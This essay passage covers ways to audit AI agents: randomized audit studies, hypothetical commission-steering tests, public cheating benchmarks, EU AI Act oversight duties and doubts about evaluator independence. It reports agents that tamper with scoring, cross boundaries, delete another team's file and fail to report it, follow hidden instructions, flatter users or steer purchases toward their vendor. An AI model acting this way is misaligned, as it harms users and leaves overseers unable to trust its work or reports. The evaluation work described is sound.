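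Knight and Zillow could stop their systems at any time but still lost hundreds of millions of dollars, because Knight had no rule for when to stop and Zillow learned too late that it should. Users of ChatGPT and Claude had no access to the older versions that would have solved their problem. They could complain, and this eventually worked because so many of them did it, but a single early complaint looked like noise.

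Users could also switch providers, sometimes without giving up the model. In the 2025 incident, misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, compared with 16% at the peak on Anthropic's own service. A second subscription is cheap insurance for someone whose work depends on an agent. If it costs $20 a month and her time is worth $40 an hour, saving one eight-hour workday pays for 16 months, provided she notices the decline in time to switch.

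## What outside audits and legal duties add

A second subscription protects one customer when one vendor's agent performs badly for a while. Thousands of other customers also want to know how well the same agent works, so it would be cheaper for one evaluator to test it and share the results with all of them. Dowding and Taylor put more hope in such evaluation than in explanations of the algorithm. But since no expert fully understands a learned algorithm, the evaluator has to judge it by its behavior.

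### How to audit a system nobody understands

Dowding and Taylor propose borrowing the audit study from social science. The researcher changes one feature of the input at random, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outputs. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used this method to test American employers for racial discrimination. Employers would not have admitted discriminating or let researchers watch them hire, and differences in employment can have many causes, so the researchers sent out fictional résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with names like Emily or Greg were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal. The study showed that the name affected employers' decisions without showing how any employer made them.

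Algorithms are easier to audit than employers because an auditor can easily send the same system thousands of requests. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial facial recognition software and found it less accurate on women and on people with darker skin. Photographs of different people vary in more ways than résumés that are identical except for the name, so this kind of audit is better at finding errors than at proving their cause. Users still learn from it which cases to check.

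Most algorithm audits look for harm to outsiders because it's mostly activists and regulators who have asked for them. Dowding and Taylor expect audits on the user's behalf to depend mainly on users who will pay for the information.

### Testing whom a shopping agent serves

The phonograph buyer's agent paid $350 when another shop charged $300, and she could not tell whether it had made a mistake or earned its vendor a commission. An audit could distinguish the two by testing whether commissions change the agent's choices. In a hypothetical audit, an auditor sets up two test shops that sell the same phonograph at those prices and sends the agent 1,000 requests to buy it as cheaply as possible. In a random half of the requests, the more expensive shop pays the agent's vendor a commission.

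| Dearer shop | Requests | Agent chose the dearer shop | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays no commission | 500 | 30 (6%) | $3 |
| Pays a commission | 500 | 80 (16%) | $8 |

The 6% measures ordinary mistakes, and the extra ten percentage points measure steering. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance in 1,000 requests. A user who makes 20 such purchases a year from shops like the second would lose $160 a year, including $100 from steering. About 300 requests would be enough to detect a gap of this size four times in five, but she would need 15 years to make that many purchases.

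The effect of commissions is hard to test because, without the vendor's cooperation, an auditor can change prices, product descriptions and the order of the listings, but not which shops pay commission. Comparing shops that are known to pay with shops that don't is a weaker test, because the agent may favor the paying shops for another reason, such as faster delivery. The auditor's requests also have to look like those of real customers, or the vendor could make the agent behave well only during the audit.

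The same design works for an investment agent. The auditor invents two funds with identical holdings, one charging half a percentage point more a year, and randomly labels one as the vendor's own. If the agent prefers the more expensive fund only when it has the vendor's label, the agent is serving the vendor. On $100,000 growing at 5% a year before the extra fee, that half point costs the client about $24,000 over 20 years, but a client can easily overlook it in a single year's returns.

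### When users want different things

These tests work because everybody would rather pay less for the same thing. Higher-order preferences differ from user to user, which is why Dowding and Taylor see limited value in general ratings, but an audit can partly address this by varying the preference. The auditor could create two test accounts with identical viewing histories, use one to tell the recommender that the viewer wants more classic films, and count the classics each account is offered. This would show whether the recommender responds to what users say they want, though not whether a particular user will enjoy the films.

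Dowding and Taylor suggest showing users what rival systems would have decided in the same case. For the invoice firm, this could replace much of the checking. Suppose the firm runs a rival agent on the same 200 invoices, and each agent gets 2% wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about eight invoices a week, and the clerk checks only those. If he still catches 70% of the paying agent's errors among them, the weekly total falls from $447 to about $191, plus the rival's fee. If the agents share half their errors, the total is about $395. Most of the saving therefore depends on the rival making different mistakes.

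Users could also pay an adviser who knows several systems and asks each user what they want, much as people pay financial advisers. Few would pay for this to save $160 a year, and an adviser who takes commissions from vendors is another double agent, working for both the vendor and the user.

The easiest help to get comes from other users. Dowding and Taylor compare this to how voters who know little about policy choose reasonably well by relying on informed friends and trusted endorsements. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. A language model classified 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. It rated 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody verified the reports, and they don't include tasks that went well, so users can't tell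 from them which agent is safer. The reports can still help users decide which permissions to withhold, such as the power to delete.

### A public rating of agents that cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, comes closer to a consumer rating. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

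| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences near the top are uncertain. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. With 25 scenarios, an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A user who never assigns the kind of task that the first agent cheats on would face little risk from it, but the second could cheat on any kind of task. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which can help users tell the two apart.

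The scores don't predict how often an agent will cheat in everyday work, because many of those tasks offer no loophole. Suppose a user delegates 1,000 tasks a year, one in 50 resembles the test scenarios, and each instance of cheating costs her $150. Cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost her about $1,900 a year, compared with about $120 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $24 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Avoiding the worst models would save her a lot, but a small difference in price or ability could outweigh the gap between the best ones.

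Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. The manufacturer whose agent followed instructions on a vendor's catalogue page would have needed this resistance score more than the cheating score. Gray Swan also rates sycophancy, which OpenAI's own launch tests did not measure before the GPT-4o update.

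A second evaluator makes such ratings easier to trust. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measures cheating, which it defines as leaving the permitted scope of a test or breaking an explicit rule. Its automated monitor reads each agent's reasoning and actions but misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. Because the two evaluators define cheating differently, users can more safely compare their rankings of the models than their percentages.

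### When a vendor may keep secrets

Auditors can learn more if vendors open their systems, but vendors often refuse. *algorithmic opacity as a principal agent problem* accepts that the risks of gaming and copying can justify a refusal. But a company hiding poor work can give the same reasons, so the article argues that regulators should not take those reasons at face value or let the company decide what to disclose.

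The article treats the public as the principal and cites a résumé-screening program at Amazon that disadvantaged women. The argument that disclosure invites gaming is weaker for a user's own agent, because she gains nothing by fooling it, although sellers could rewrite their product pages if they knew exactly how a shopping agent ranks them. The article recommends tailoring disclosure to its audience, and this table does so for a shopping agent.

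| Information | Could sellers exploit it? | Could rivals copy it? | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent errs, and in whose favor | No | No | Everyone |
| Which shops pay commissions | Hardly | Hardly | Everyone |
| The general character of the training data | Hardly | Somewhat | Users and auditors |
| The exact ranking rule | Yes | Yes | Auditors under a duty of secrecy |

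Error patterns are useful because a company can disclose them without exposing how its system works. Suppose an auditor finds 100 purchases in which the agent's error favored either the user or the vendor, and 70 favored the vendor. If errors were equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 audits. With only 20 errors, at least 70% would favor the vendor by chance about 6% of the time. A lopsided pattern can still have an innocent cause, such as better product data from the shops that pay, so the company could rebut the article's presumption in favor of disclosure by explaining the pattern.

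Auditors need some secrecy themselves. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, since a model trained on them could score well without behaving well. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the questions are fair.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and education. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

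Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use such systems in their work. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents (summarized in the European Commission's *Article 26*). The duty to keep logs applies only to logs under the deployer's control. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*).

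Neither article applies yet. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly gave Brussels more time.

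Article 14 imposes a bonding cost on vendors by requiring them to build in the means of oversight. Article 26 adds to the user's burden. A company that buys hiring software is the principal, and the Act will require it to spend money on monitoring, largely to protect applicants. The company may also benefit, because six months of logs would let it compare an agent's work before and after a decline. Claude Code, by contrast, deletes its session logs much sooner unless users change a setting.

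How well the monitoring works depends on how the company organizes it. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an organizational chart doesn't prove oversight. A company needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Knight Capital had senior staff watching its losses but no such trigger. Even with a trigger, a competent reviewer may approve almost everything, as Anthropic's testers did. Deployers also follow the provider's instructions when they monitor a system, so the provider has some influence over which faults they look for.

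### What an ordinary user can demand

Someone who uses an agent privately is not a deployer under the Act, and a shopping agent is not normally a high-risk system. Other EU rules give private users limited rights.

| What she wants | Relevant right | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's logs | Data protection law lets her request the personal data a company holds about her | It need not include a complete record of the agent's actions |
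| An explanation | Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to one for certain high-risk decisions | It covers decisions that a deployer makes about her, such as a refused loan |
| Reversal of a decision | Data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions about them | It seldom covers choices her own agent makes for her |
| Reversal of a purchase | Consumer law lets her return most online purchases within 14 days | It excludes shares and other things whose price moves with the market |

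The right to return goods is probably the most useful to someone who delegates her shopping, although lawmakers did not have agents in mind when they wrote it. She can send back the $350 phonograph without proving that anybody steered her. She still has to notice the better price within two weeks, so a comparison service would make the right more useful.

### How much monitoring is left

A good rating can save a firm more than its share of the auditor's costs, because it can make other checks unnecessary. Suppose a rating leads the invoice firm to an agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong instead of 2%. Without checks, the errors cost $300 a week. Having the clerk check every invoice would cost $267 and prevent only $210 of that loss, so the firm stops checking, and its weekly cost of checks and errors falls from $447 to $300.

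If the rating is wrong and the new agent also gets 2% wrong, the firm loses $600 a week without knowing it. Relying on the rating alone therefore saves money on average only if the rating is right at least slightly more than half the time. Checking a random 50 invoices a week would cost $67 and would show over time whether the rating holds for this firm. The firm would still save $80 a week if the rating is right.

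Ratings also go out of date. Gray Swan's five newest model reports are dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 came from the software around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it. Outside audits can do much of the work of choosing an agent and looking for steering, but the user still has to notice when her own agent changes or misunderstands what she wants.

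### Who audits the auditors

An auditor is one more agent whose work users cannot fully observe, and demand for auditors is growing. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026) describes doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

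Funding is one reason to doubt outside evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, according to Faisal. It is also developing 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, though that partnership did not prevent a very poor result for Nvidia's model on hidden instructions.

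The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires those who adopt it to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot remove evaluators' fear that a harsh report will lose them future access. That fear resembles the concern for reputation in Prat's model, except that the evaluator is trying to please the company instead of the users who rely on the report.

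Users can learn an auditor's motives from disclosure, but not whether those motives affect its findings. A regulator could test the auditor's competence with an agent that steers by a known amount. An auditor that sends 300 requests should detect ten points of steering four times in five. One miss would therefore prove little, but three in a row would happen by bad luck less than 1% of the time.

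The regulator can use the résumé method to test auditors for favoritism. It would give them identical records of an agent's behavior, attribute the records at random to a company with ties to the auditor or to one without, and compare the verdicts. This works only for records that don't reveal which model produced them, and auditors who suspected a test would take more care to be impartial.
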